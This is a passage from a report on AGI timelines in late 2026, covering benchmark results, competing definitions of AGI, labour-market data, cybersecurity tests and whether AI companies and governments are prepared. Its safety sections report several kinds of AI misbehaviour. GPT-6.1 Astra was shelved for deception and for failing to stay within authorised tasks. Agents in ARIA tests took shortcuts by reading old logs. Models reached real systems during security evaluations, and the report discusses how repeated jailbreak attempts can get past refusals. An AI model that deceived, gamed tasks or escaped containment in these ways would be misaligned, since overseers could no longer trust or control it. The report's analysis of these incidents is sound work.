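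This record is a good reason to move the panel's 2050 date earlier. Its members underestimated AI progress on several questions that have already been resolved, and people who underestimate one year of progress are likely to underestimate ten. The record is much weaker evidence for any particular AGI date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that someone can expect rapid gains on tests and still expect AGI late, because they don't think the tests measure what AGI requires. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away.

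Revenue has the same limitation. It shows that customers find AI worth paying for, but a product can earn $100 billion a year by helping workers without being able to replace them. Most forecasters also expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd agrees they were right. The AI Forecast Ledger shows a similar pattern in a very small sample. The one successful prediction it lists was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four failures were about work, including predictions that radiologists would become obsolete and that agents would join the workforce in 2025.

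The general accuracy of forecasting platforms doesn't settle the matter either. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but the researchers found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of expert forecast, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable. It concluded that the forecasts neither establish nor rule out that AGI will arrive soon. Nobody can have a record of dating AGI correctly until a system meets a standard like Hassabis's, and a good record of forecasting test scores and sales doesn't show whether 2027 or 2029 is the better guess.

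## What counts as AGI and what current systems still lack

Greg Brockman believes AGI has arrived, and Hassabis expects it in two to three years. They could still agree on everything today's systems can do, because they define AGI differently. The definition also affects which test results matter. Office work, for example, is central to OpenAI's definition but only a small part of Hassabis's.

### The thresholds compared

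Hassabis's definition of AGI covers everything a human mind can do. At Davos in January, he said this includes scientific breakthroughs like Einstein's and artistic ones like Picasso's or Mozart's, according to heise online. Abilities that no person has, such as thinking in 14 dimensions, would belong to superintelligence.

OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and Shane Legg's minimal AGI only has to match a typical person. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

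*Levels of AGI*, a framework that Legg and other Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, uses a scale instead of a single threshold. It rates a system by the range of tasks it can do and how well it does them compared with adults who have the relevant skills. A "competent" AGI would do at least as well as half of these adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and a "superhuman" one would beat all of them.

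| Threshold | What the system must do | Whom it has to match or beat |
|---|---|---|
| Legg's minimal AGI | The mental tasks a typical person can do | A typical person |
| OpenAI | Most economically valuable work, with a high degree of autonomy | People who do that work |
| ARC Prize | Learn any skill a human can, as efficiently | Human learners |
| *Levels of AGI* | A wide range of non-physical tasks | From half of skilled adults to all of them, depending on the level |
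| Hassabis | Everything a human mind can do | The most original people as well as typical ones |

A hypothetical system called Clerk does bookkeeping, programming, contract drafting and customer service better than most people in those jobs. It learns nothing lasting from its work, so it can't gradually master a new hobby as a typical person can. Given a puzzling experimental result, it only adjusts existing theories. If jobs like these make up most economically valuable work, Clerk is AGI by OpenAI's definition. It falls short of minimal AGI because it can't learn over months, and much further short of what Hassabis requires.

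The thresholds also aren't in order of difficulty. A system that could learn anything a typical person can, but did no job better than the people already doing it, would be a minimal AGI and still fail OpenAI's definition.

Brockman could therefore call Clerk AGI without contradicting Hassabis's forecast that AGI was two to three years away. It is still unclear whether any real system has reached Clerk's level. EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that Astra's puzzle scores don't settle this, and that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional work. The omission is surprising because OpenAI defines AGI in terms of work.

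### Unfamiliar games, computer work and robots

ARC-AGI-3 is the test on which AI improved most in 2026. An AI agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but it isn't told the rules or the goal (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). It has to experiment to work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and then win. A score of 100% means the agent finished every level of every game in no more actions than the human baseline. To set this baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

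| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at the test's launch | 0.51% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

The best score went from about 0.5% to 100% in less than eight months. ARC Prize had expected AI to still need more actions than people even after it could finish the games. Instead, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

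It was much less cost-efficient. ARC Prize spent $18,817 on the run that scored 99.9%. It paid human testers $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same sum would have bought about 1,470 human attempts.

Few models can explore an unfamiliar world, and success at fixed puzzles is evidently a poor guide to whether a model can. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at 89% on the first ARC-AGI test, which uses fixed puzzles, but at 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests exploration. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 90.2% and 10.05% on the same two tests.

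ARC Prize calls Astra's results a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations. The results are therefore good evidence that the best models can learn something new, but weak evidence that they can do so in every field.

AI does less well at everyday computer work, which is messier. In September, Astra still failed more than a quarter of the tasks on part of OSWorld 2.0.

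Hassabis's definition of AGI requires cognitive abilities but not a body, so robotics matters less to it than to OpenAI's. OpenAI's definition requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work, which includes building, cleaning and nursing, so a system confined to a computer might never meet it. Yann LeCun complained in October that no robot could do a task without training for it. His complaint is about unfamiliar tasks, so it would still hold if AI controlled robots well at tasks they had practised.

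### The abilities Hassabis says are missing

In January 2026, Hassabis said AI still lacked continual learning, better use of context, long-term planning and original ideas. In April, talking to the start-up investor Y Combinator, he added memory and consistent reasoning, according to 24matins. Most of these were already on the list he gave Kantrowitz in January 2025, when he expected AGI in three to five years.

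He said AI has a "goldfish brain" to illustrate its lack of continual learning. Developers train a model and then fix its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The model can look something up on the internet, but this doesn't change its weights, and it loses the information when the session ends. After a year of use, it has no more information about its users' work than on the first day, unless it can consult notes or its developers retrain it.

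A proper test would give one system months of work and check whether it improved at related tasks without retraining or losing older skills. ARC-AGI-3 tests only a short version of this, because everything to be learned is within one game. The closest thing to learning after training comes from the test's annual contest. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part with 72.56%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal credits the year's progress partly to test-time adaptation, adjusting a system to the problem it is working on. At the end of 2026, the best systems can learn a new set of rules within a task faster than most people, but none of these results shows learning that lasts for months.

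Long-term memory is a related problem. Developers have tried to solve it by enlarging the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, but assistants with large windows still lose track of what they are doing. Hassabis also considers the approach wasteful, because a model processes everything in its context equally while the brain picks out what matters.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much a model's memory can affect its results. In July the company let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories, and its score tripled. Sol then solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

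Memory also explains why Astra scored only 63% without OpenAI's supporting software, so much of its apparent failure to understand the games was probably forgetting. In this standard set-up, Astra kept only the notes it wrote, while OpenAI's software also let it keep its earlier reasoning. The gap was largest at low reasoning effort, where Astra scored 17.5% without the software and 98% with it.

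These results concern memory within a single game. To remember a project from last spring, an assistant has to decide what to keep before it knows what will matter. Writing notes in the standard set-up is a small version of that task, and Astra did worse when it had to rely on its notes.

Planning over long periods means dividing a distant goal into steps and changing them when something goes wrong. METR measures one kind of long-term planning with its time horizon for software tasks, and by April the best model could complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time. Research projects are harder because nobody supplies the steps. R&D World describes agents that were each given $3,000 and six days to carry out research. They were able to keep working for the six days, reviewing the literature, writing code, running experiments and producing papers. Their main weakness was judging which ideas deserved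 the time, as they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and made poor use of reviewers' comments. This is probably the experiment with pre-Astra agents that Kapoor and colleagues reported in July, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

Hassabis complains that models are inconsistent because they can solve a difficult mathematical problem and then make an elementary mistake in logic, often with complete confidence. A single average score hides this inconsistency. ARIA (2026), the British government's agency for speculative research, describes two benchmarks that treat it differently. For the Albert Benchmark, researchers run a model three times in each simulated world and report the best run, which shows what the model can do at its best. For the Alloy Benchmark, they make 50 attempts with each model and configuration, so they can also see how often and in what ways it fails.

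Some apparent inconsistency comes from bad tests. Physicists led by a group at Yale re-graded six widely used physics tests and found that only 12 of 250 answers marked wrong were physics errors by the model, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). The best models had scored as low as 30%, and their scores rose to as much as 94% after the researchers corrected the flawed questions.

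Even 94% is not enough for long tasks. If a model gets each step right 94% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about an even chance of making at least one mistake in 11 steps. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are uneven too. In the standard set-up, its score fell from 35.2% with no extended reasoning to half that with a little, then rose with more. Models have become much more consistent, but users still can't assume that a model that can do a hard task can also do an easier one.

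### Whether the autumn's proofs were original

The evidence about AI's originality changed more in 2026 than the evidence about its other abilities. In May, Castelvecchi's *Nature* article *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (2026) still described AI systems as "mostly rehashing techniques" from the existing literature.

That month AI also disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily about a later Nature report, quotes the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan calling this real conceptual progress. He thought the AI had introduced some small new abstractions rather than simply searching by brute force, though it was still combining ideas that mathematicians had already published.

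In October, OpenAI's model went further and proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Many practical problems, such as finding the best way to divide up a network, are too hard to solve exactly, so computer scientists look for approximate answers. The conjecture implies that for many of these problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in a very large class. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction.

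A construction is a mathematical object that someone invents to make an argument work. If Moshkovitz is right, the model had no such object to copy from the literature, and "rehashing" no longer describes the best AI mathematics. Experts on the problem are also the people most likely to recognise a borrowed idea.

Hassabis, however, wants AGI to pose groundbreaking conjectures as well as prove them. In *LLMs can't jump*, Google DeepMind researcher Zahavy (2026) explains why someone might treat these as separate abilities. He uses three categories from the philosopher Charles Peirce: deduction applies a known rule to a case, induction infers a rule from many cases, and abduction proposes a new hypothesis to explain something puzzling.

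Zahavy thinks a current language model could plausibly work out the consequences of general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions, but he doubts it could find those assumptions itself. Einstein had too few observations to reach them by induction, and he couldn't deduce them because they were his premises. Zahavy concludes that language models are "structurally incapable" of this step.

The autumn's proofs don't refute him, since he expected AI to master deduction, but they make his categories look less distinct. Mathematicians usually can't deduce which new object a proof needs. They guess that a certain kind of object would work, try to build it and check. That is close to abduction, and a model that invented the construction for the Unique Games Conjecture probably did something like it, so "structurally incapable" now seems too strong.

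Posing the right question takes more than the ability to prove a stated conjecture. Khot and Bernhard Riemann stated their conjectures precisely, so anyone trying to prove them knew what would count as success. When Einstein began to ask why gravity and acceleration feel the same, nobody could have checked whether the question was worth years of his life. Science and Technology Daily gives the example of Max Planck, who had a formula that matched measurements of radiation well but kept asking why it worked, and arrived at the idea that energy comes in discrete amounts.

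In the known cases, people have mostly chosen the question. Anthropic (2026) described a physics result that OpenAI announced in February, in which researchers identified the problem and a model found a simpler and more general formula. The physics paper's main finding would have been interesting even without the formula.

This division of work is weaker evidence of a limit than it may seem. Companies and mathematicians gave AI famous problems because everyone would recognise a solution, so the systems had little chance to suggest their own. It can also take years to recognise that a question is important. If an AI posed a question in 2028 as important as Khot's, specialists might not realise it by October 2029.

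### Attempts to run the Einstein test

Several groups have built language models trained only on text written before a chosen date, which is the first requirement of Hassabis's Einstein test. The results so far are poor, but the models are also very weak.

The most direct attempt was by Michael Hla, an independent researcher, who trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity, according to Science and Technology Daily. He gave the model descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, in which a person inside can't tell gravity from acceleration. The thought experiment made the test easier, because it was one of Einstein's own steps towards general relativity.

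One of the model's answers included the suggestion that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but did not develop it. Most of its attempts failed, and its answers usually imitated the language of old physics without showing an understanding of how the phenomena were connected.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on English text from before 1931. They quote Hassabis's question about relativity as an example of what such models could test. Talkie can't be used for that test, because relativity was already well known by 1930. Researchers could instead test it on later ideas, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computation.

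In an early experiment, Levine and colleagues gave models trained on old text some examples of computer programs and asked them to write new ones. The models solved only problems that needed one simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, a model saw a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests it understood what it means to reverse an operation, but that is still very far from developing a new scientific theory.

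Keeping later knowledge out was as difficult as expected. Facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War got into talkie even though Levine and colleagues had filtered its training text for anachronisms. They found that modern software for reading scanned pages sometimes inserted modern facts, while older software made so many errors that models learned from its output only 30% as efficiently as from human transcriptions. They also used recent Claude models to train talkie to hold a conversation, which was another way for modern ideas to get in.

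Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, came closer to the date Hassabis proposed. Their TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and a cut-off two years before Einstein completed general relativity. They restricted its instruction training to vocabulary found in the historical sources, which should reduce the influence of modern ideas. They then used 2,344 historical events to measure its historical knowledge and check for knowledge from after the cut-off.

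None of this is a fair test of what the best AI can do, because these models were trained on far less text. Talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens and TypewriterLM on 54 billion, about 1% and 0.2% of the 20 to 30 trillion that LeCun gives for a large modern model. A model trained on that little modern text would probably fail to discover relativity too, and nobody would treat its failure as evidence about Astra or Gemini.

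The shortage is also permanent. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Unless researchers find a way to train equally capable models on much less text, nobody will be able to run the Einstein test on a model as strong as today's best within the period Hassabis forecasts. Such a method would be the kind of breakthrough he says AGI may need.

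Invented worlds avoid the problem because their laws don't appear in any book. ARIA put agents in simulated worlds with hidden rules and tested whether they could discover the rules by experiment. When old logs were visible, some agents sometimes took a shortcut by inspecting earlier attempts instead of running new experiments.

AI models have had mixed results in working out the rules of artificial worlds. Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. It produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, Astra wrote compact descriptions of each game's rules and used them to plan. Zeng and colleagues had already scored about 99% on the test's public games in July. Their software had existing Claude models write the rules as a program, test it against what happened and revise it, without changing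 the models themselves.

The difference may be that Astra and the Claude models could state a rule and test it, while the planetary model mainly learned to predict. That gives some support to the view that AI can do science. But people supplied the scientific method in Zeng and colleagues' system, and an ARC-AGI-3 game is simple enough for an ordinary person to work out in minutes, whereas physicists needed more than two centuries to get from Newton's theory of gravity to Einstein's.

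### Results that would change minds

The claim that AGI is already here is the easiest to test. OpenAI could publish Astra's GDPval results, and employers could report how much of a job Astra completes without a person checking its work. If Astra outperformed professionals in most occupations, critics would have to accept that it met OpenAI's definition, at least for desk work. Talk of "the AGI era" would seem unjustified if companies were still supervising most of Astra's work a year from now.

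Hassabis's forecast depends on several advances arriving together. If each of the five missing abilities had an independent 80% chance of being in place by October 2029, the chance of having all five would be only 33%. They probably aren't independent, because better memory would help with planning, and AI that can do research might produce several of them at once. The most persuasive early sign would be a model that gets better at a job over several months without retraining. If the best models at the end of 2027 still lose what they learn after every session, the October 2029 forecast will be hard to defend.

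People who doubt that AI can be original would be most convinced if an AI chose a question that specialists then took up. Gary Marcus doubts that success in mathematics will carry over to fields without proof checkers, so an AI's hypothesis in biology or medicine that later experiments confirmed would persuade him more than another theorem. LeCun would have to reconsider if a system built on a language model handled an unfamiliar physical task as easily as a teenager learns to drive. If much stronger models repeatedly failed at such tasks, that would support both men's views.

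Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their research experiment with newer agents, and the results could count against their view. If expert reviewers began to accept the resulting papers, the gap the team sees between checkable and open-ended work would be closing. ARC Prize is also considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI's ability to improve itself. A model came within a tenth of a percentage point of a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 about five months after its release. If models did as well on a test of open-ended innovation as quickly, that would be strong evidence for the shortest timelines.

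## Whether society is unprepared

A country could be well prepared for cyberattacks and badly prepared for mass unemployment, so the warning that society is unprepared means little until someone specifies who has to be ready and for what. A fairer standard than preventing every harm is whether the people responsible could respond before the damage became hard to reverse, using plans and powers they already had. The table applies that standard to the areas where AGI would put the most pressure on people and institutions.

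| Area | Who has to be ready | What should be in place before AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Work and incomes | Workers, employers and benefit agencies | A way to replace lost wages for millions of people, possibly for years |
| Security | Software maintainers, companies and public services | The ability to find and fix flaws before attackers use them |
| Company safety | AI developers | Tests that can stop a release, and control over models still inside the company |
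| Government and the public | Testing bodies, legislators and voters | Officials who can judge a new model before people depend on it, and who can act on what they find |

Hassabis's examples come from security and economics. He told Axios in May that Anthropic's Mythos model, which had surprised businesses and governments, was "probably a good warning shot across the bow". He also complained that his economist friends were still not taking AGI seriously enough. He expected the next year of AI agents, more than half of which has now passed, to be "a little bit like a practice run" for AGI.

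### Work and incomes

The US labour market has held up so far, with unemployment falling to 4.0% in November 2026. Carl Weinberg, chief economist at High Frequency Economics, called the month's figures "awesomely strong" because most people who want a job already have one. But Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes the fall to about 178,000 people leaving the labour force, which has shrunk by 1 million in a year. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000.

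People who lose a job to AI and stop looking for another don't count as unemployed, so the unemployment rate could stay low even if AI put many people out of work. But retirements and lower immigration also shrink the labour force, and CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation. The monthly totals are too broad to show how much AI affects employment.

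Goldman Sachs measures this more directly by counting the layoffs that companies attribute to AI. Its economists found 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, explains that the count covers only announced layoffs, so it misses employers that stop hiring or don't replace people who quit. In June, Goldman used a model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries, more than twice the average rate of announced layoffs.

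The count may also overstate how much work AI has taken over. A company can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or cut staff to pay for AI that can't yet do their jobs. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks layoff announcements, said in April that AI was taking the money for jobs whether or not it was replacing them. The number of announced cuts that employers blame on AI also hasn't risen steadily. His firm counted a record 38,579 in May and only 1,265 in October.

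Meanwhile, AI has created construction work. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. Subtracting the layoffs from this figure would be meaningless, because it is an estimate rather than a count and the jobs end when construction does. These jobs also do little for most of the people AI has hurt, who worked in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs.

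AI's effects on jobs seem to be spreading. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that in August Goldman found them "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", but by late October a Goldman memo also described them in finance, telecommunications and administrative services. According to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, workers aged 35 and older are suffering most, and finding a new job now takes about five weeks longer.

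Unemployment insurance can handle a five-week delay. Most US states pay part of a worker's former wage for up to 26 weeks, with some extra weeks when unemployment is high. That suits someone who will soon find similar work, but it would do much less for someone whose whole occupation was disappearing.

Goldman economist Joseph Briggs estimates that AI could displace one worker in 11 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). In a US labour force of about 170 million, that would be roughly 15 million people, more than 70 times the layoffs counted so far. Briggs also finds that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for recessions. If they do so again, the low number of layoffs today is weak evidence about the future, because much of the displacement could come in one bad year, when ordinary layoffs are already straining the benefit system.

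Goldman's forecasters expect nearly full employment through 2027, with AI displacement having "a larger impact in subsequent years" (quoted in Cameron, 2026, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*). Hassabis expects AGI in those later years, and a system that met his definition could do the jobs of far more than one worker in 11.

The US could improvise a response, as it did at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. In March 2020 Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, although many states paid people late because their computer systems were outdated. That money covered a temporary shutdown, so borrowing it made sense. Replacing wages for years would need a lasting source of revenue, and the US funds unemployment insurance mainly by taxing employers' payrolls, which would shrink if AI replaced workers.

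Pay and benefits are becoming a smaller part of the economy. International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) that they made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. The year is on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929. Labour's share was falling long before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the only cause. Still, a safety net that depends on wages loses funding relative to the economy just when more people need it.

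### Security

The evidence that AI has advanced faster than society has prepared is much stronger in computer security. In April the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack would take human experts an estimated 20 hours.

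AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, which follows many recommended defensive practices and contains no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models broke in without human help every time they completed a run. The figures below are from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

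| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No success | No success |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two Astra models came out less than three months apart, and the newer one cut the time and cost by about 60%. Besides running known hacking tools, the models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier networks. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said his team had expected the network to resist attack for much longer.

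The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a large company has staff or software watching for intruders. A mistake in the set-up gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking, so its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect performance in public use.

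Other tests have found limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence that current AI can break into a carefully built network that nobody is watching, but much weaker evidence that it can break into a bank with a security team on duty all night.

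These limits may not last until AGI. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated eight months. If the faster pace held for the 22 months until Hassabis's window opens, that length would grow about 25-fold. Such trends can stop, but a network that is barely safe from today's models will probably not be safe in late 2028.

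Real attacks have increased more slowly than the models' abilities. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers using software designed to test a client's defences. They run it on cheap open models, or on commercial ones through illegal resellers, so a refusal by GPT-6.2 Astra wouldn't stop them.

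The NCSC adds that none of the weaknesses these attacks exploit is new, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. This is encouraging because defenders already know what to do, but they also knew before AI arrived, and many didn't do it. "For decades, we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap," Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in remarks prepared for the launch of its annual review (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Even state-backed hackers often get in through flaws that already have a fix.

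In October defenders had to respond urgently to two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Both flaws were more than a decade old. According to Constantin (2026) in *A structural failure*, the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, had found one of them in 2024 but couldn't agree on a fix. Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security* that people at first thought nobody could exploit the bugs. In 2026 a security team called Calif worked out how to do it, with some help from AI.

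The response mostly worked. The foundation and the researchers spent months secretly preparing the largest web hosts to install the fixes before the public release on 21 October. The plan survived a leak a day before the release, reported in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026). According to *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* (Dowling, 2026), the UK took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution while staff installed the fixes. Amazon detected some attacks before the release, but the mass hacking that Whittaker had expected didn't follow.

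By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The quiet outcome can't settle this, because it could reflect either a successful defence or an exaggerated threat. Whittaker's view that defenders were lucky seems the most reasonable. The flaws were hard to exploit, which probably held back most attackers, and many servers were still unpatched more than a week later.

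The defence also relied on a long head start and very few people. Whittaker points to a Reuters interview in which the foundation's director said it had one full-time member of staff. Bug reports are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same. Defenders won't always have months to prepare. In July attackers began using a flaw in WordPress, the website software, about 90 minutes after its fix came out, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). The biggest hosts and governments have shown they can handle one well-coordinated emergency, but small organisations that update their software irregularly are not ready for frequent ones.

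### Safety inside the AI companies

AI companies have written standards for deciding when a model is dangerous, but they apply those standards themselves. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating when it released the model in November, and AISI said its own results supported the rating. OpenAI added protections because of the rating but still released the model.

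Much then depends on how well those protections work. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, eight attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky, so a persistent attacker might lose access before succeeding.

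OpenAI had a different reason for shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. Reuters reported this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), and the Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Shelving a model so close to release is expensive, so this is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release. It also suggests that OpenAI can't yet reliably train the behaviour it wants. The next version came out about seven weeks later.

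Two employees of AI companies have resigned in protest. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, considers current models low-risk but personally puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

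Two resignations can't show what most staff think, and people who leave in protest are likely to be the most worried. Robinson's criticism still deserves attention because his job required him to know how OpenAI tested its models. OpenAI's reply is consistent with the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra but doesn't address the complaint about culture. Hubinger's estimate is perhaps the most telling of these statements, since he still works at Anthropic and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger of what it builds.

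Security tests have also failed to contain the companies' models. In his September article, Martin reports that over the summer models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during these evaluations. Most got in by simple means, such as reusing passwords or keys that someone had left exposed. Whoever was responsible for those weaknesses, a company that can't reliably contain an agent in 2026 isn't ready to contain AGI, which would be better at finding a way out.

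### Governments and voters

Governments need people who understand frontier models and the power to act on what those people find. Britain has the people at AISI, which the government set up in 2023 and which had studied more than 30 frontier systems within about two years. AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the world's most capable hacking models, from 10 to 13 November, before the public could use it.

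AISI's stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of AI's risks, which is research rather than regulation. It published the Zero Energy results about two weeks after OpenAI put the model on sale. The results cover only OpenAI's models, although AISI expects to test other companies' models later. In the US, a rule requiring tests before release was only a possible executive order when Hassabis discussed it in May.

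Testers also struggle to keep up with the models. The Zero Energy test network took five months to build, and the first Astra models tested on it solved it. AISI now needs a harder network to tell whether the next model is better at hacking, and OpenAI may release that model before that network is ready.

Britain's cyber defence agency, the NCSC, has money and plans, though most of the plans are new. The Martin article on the NCSC's annual review describes a four-week trial in which frontier AI searched government networks for weaknesses. The government expanded the trial after it worked, and it found hundreds of possible problems, some critical. The NCSC is also spending £70 million on a centre to look for flaws in national infrastructure and £60 million on the first phase of a network of defensive AI agents. It forecasts that criminals are "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware in a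 ransomware attack on British infrastructure by 2028, so the defences may have to work before AGI exists.

Officials disagree about whether attackers or defenders will be ahead by then. The review argues that defenders keep a structural advantage because they own their networks and can change them, but adds that this is "not a given". David Chismon, a senior technologist at the same agency, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough. Both views can be right if defenders invest quickly. After the Zero Energy results, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that the models' progress had changed the risks for every organisation.

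Voters have become politically active about AI, mostly over effects they can already see. Cameron reports that J.P. Morgan Asset Management counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in the November elections, and 40 went against development. Electricity and water use were prominent complaints, and fear of losing jobs has added to the wider opposition. The votes are strong evidence that people will act against AI when they object to something nearby, but little evidence of whether the same people expect AGI by 2029 or have thought about what it would mean for them. In Todd's comparison, the public was among the groups that most underestimated recent progress.

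This opposition could make governments better prepared by giving politicians a reason to deal with AI, and it could also take up their attention with planning disputes. Blocking a data centre may keep a town's electricity bills down, but it doesn't replace lost wages or fix flaws in software such as PHP.

### Whether slow adoption leaves time to adapt

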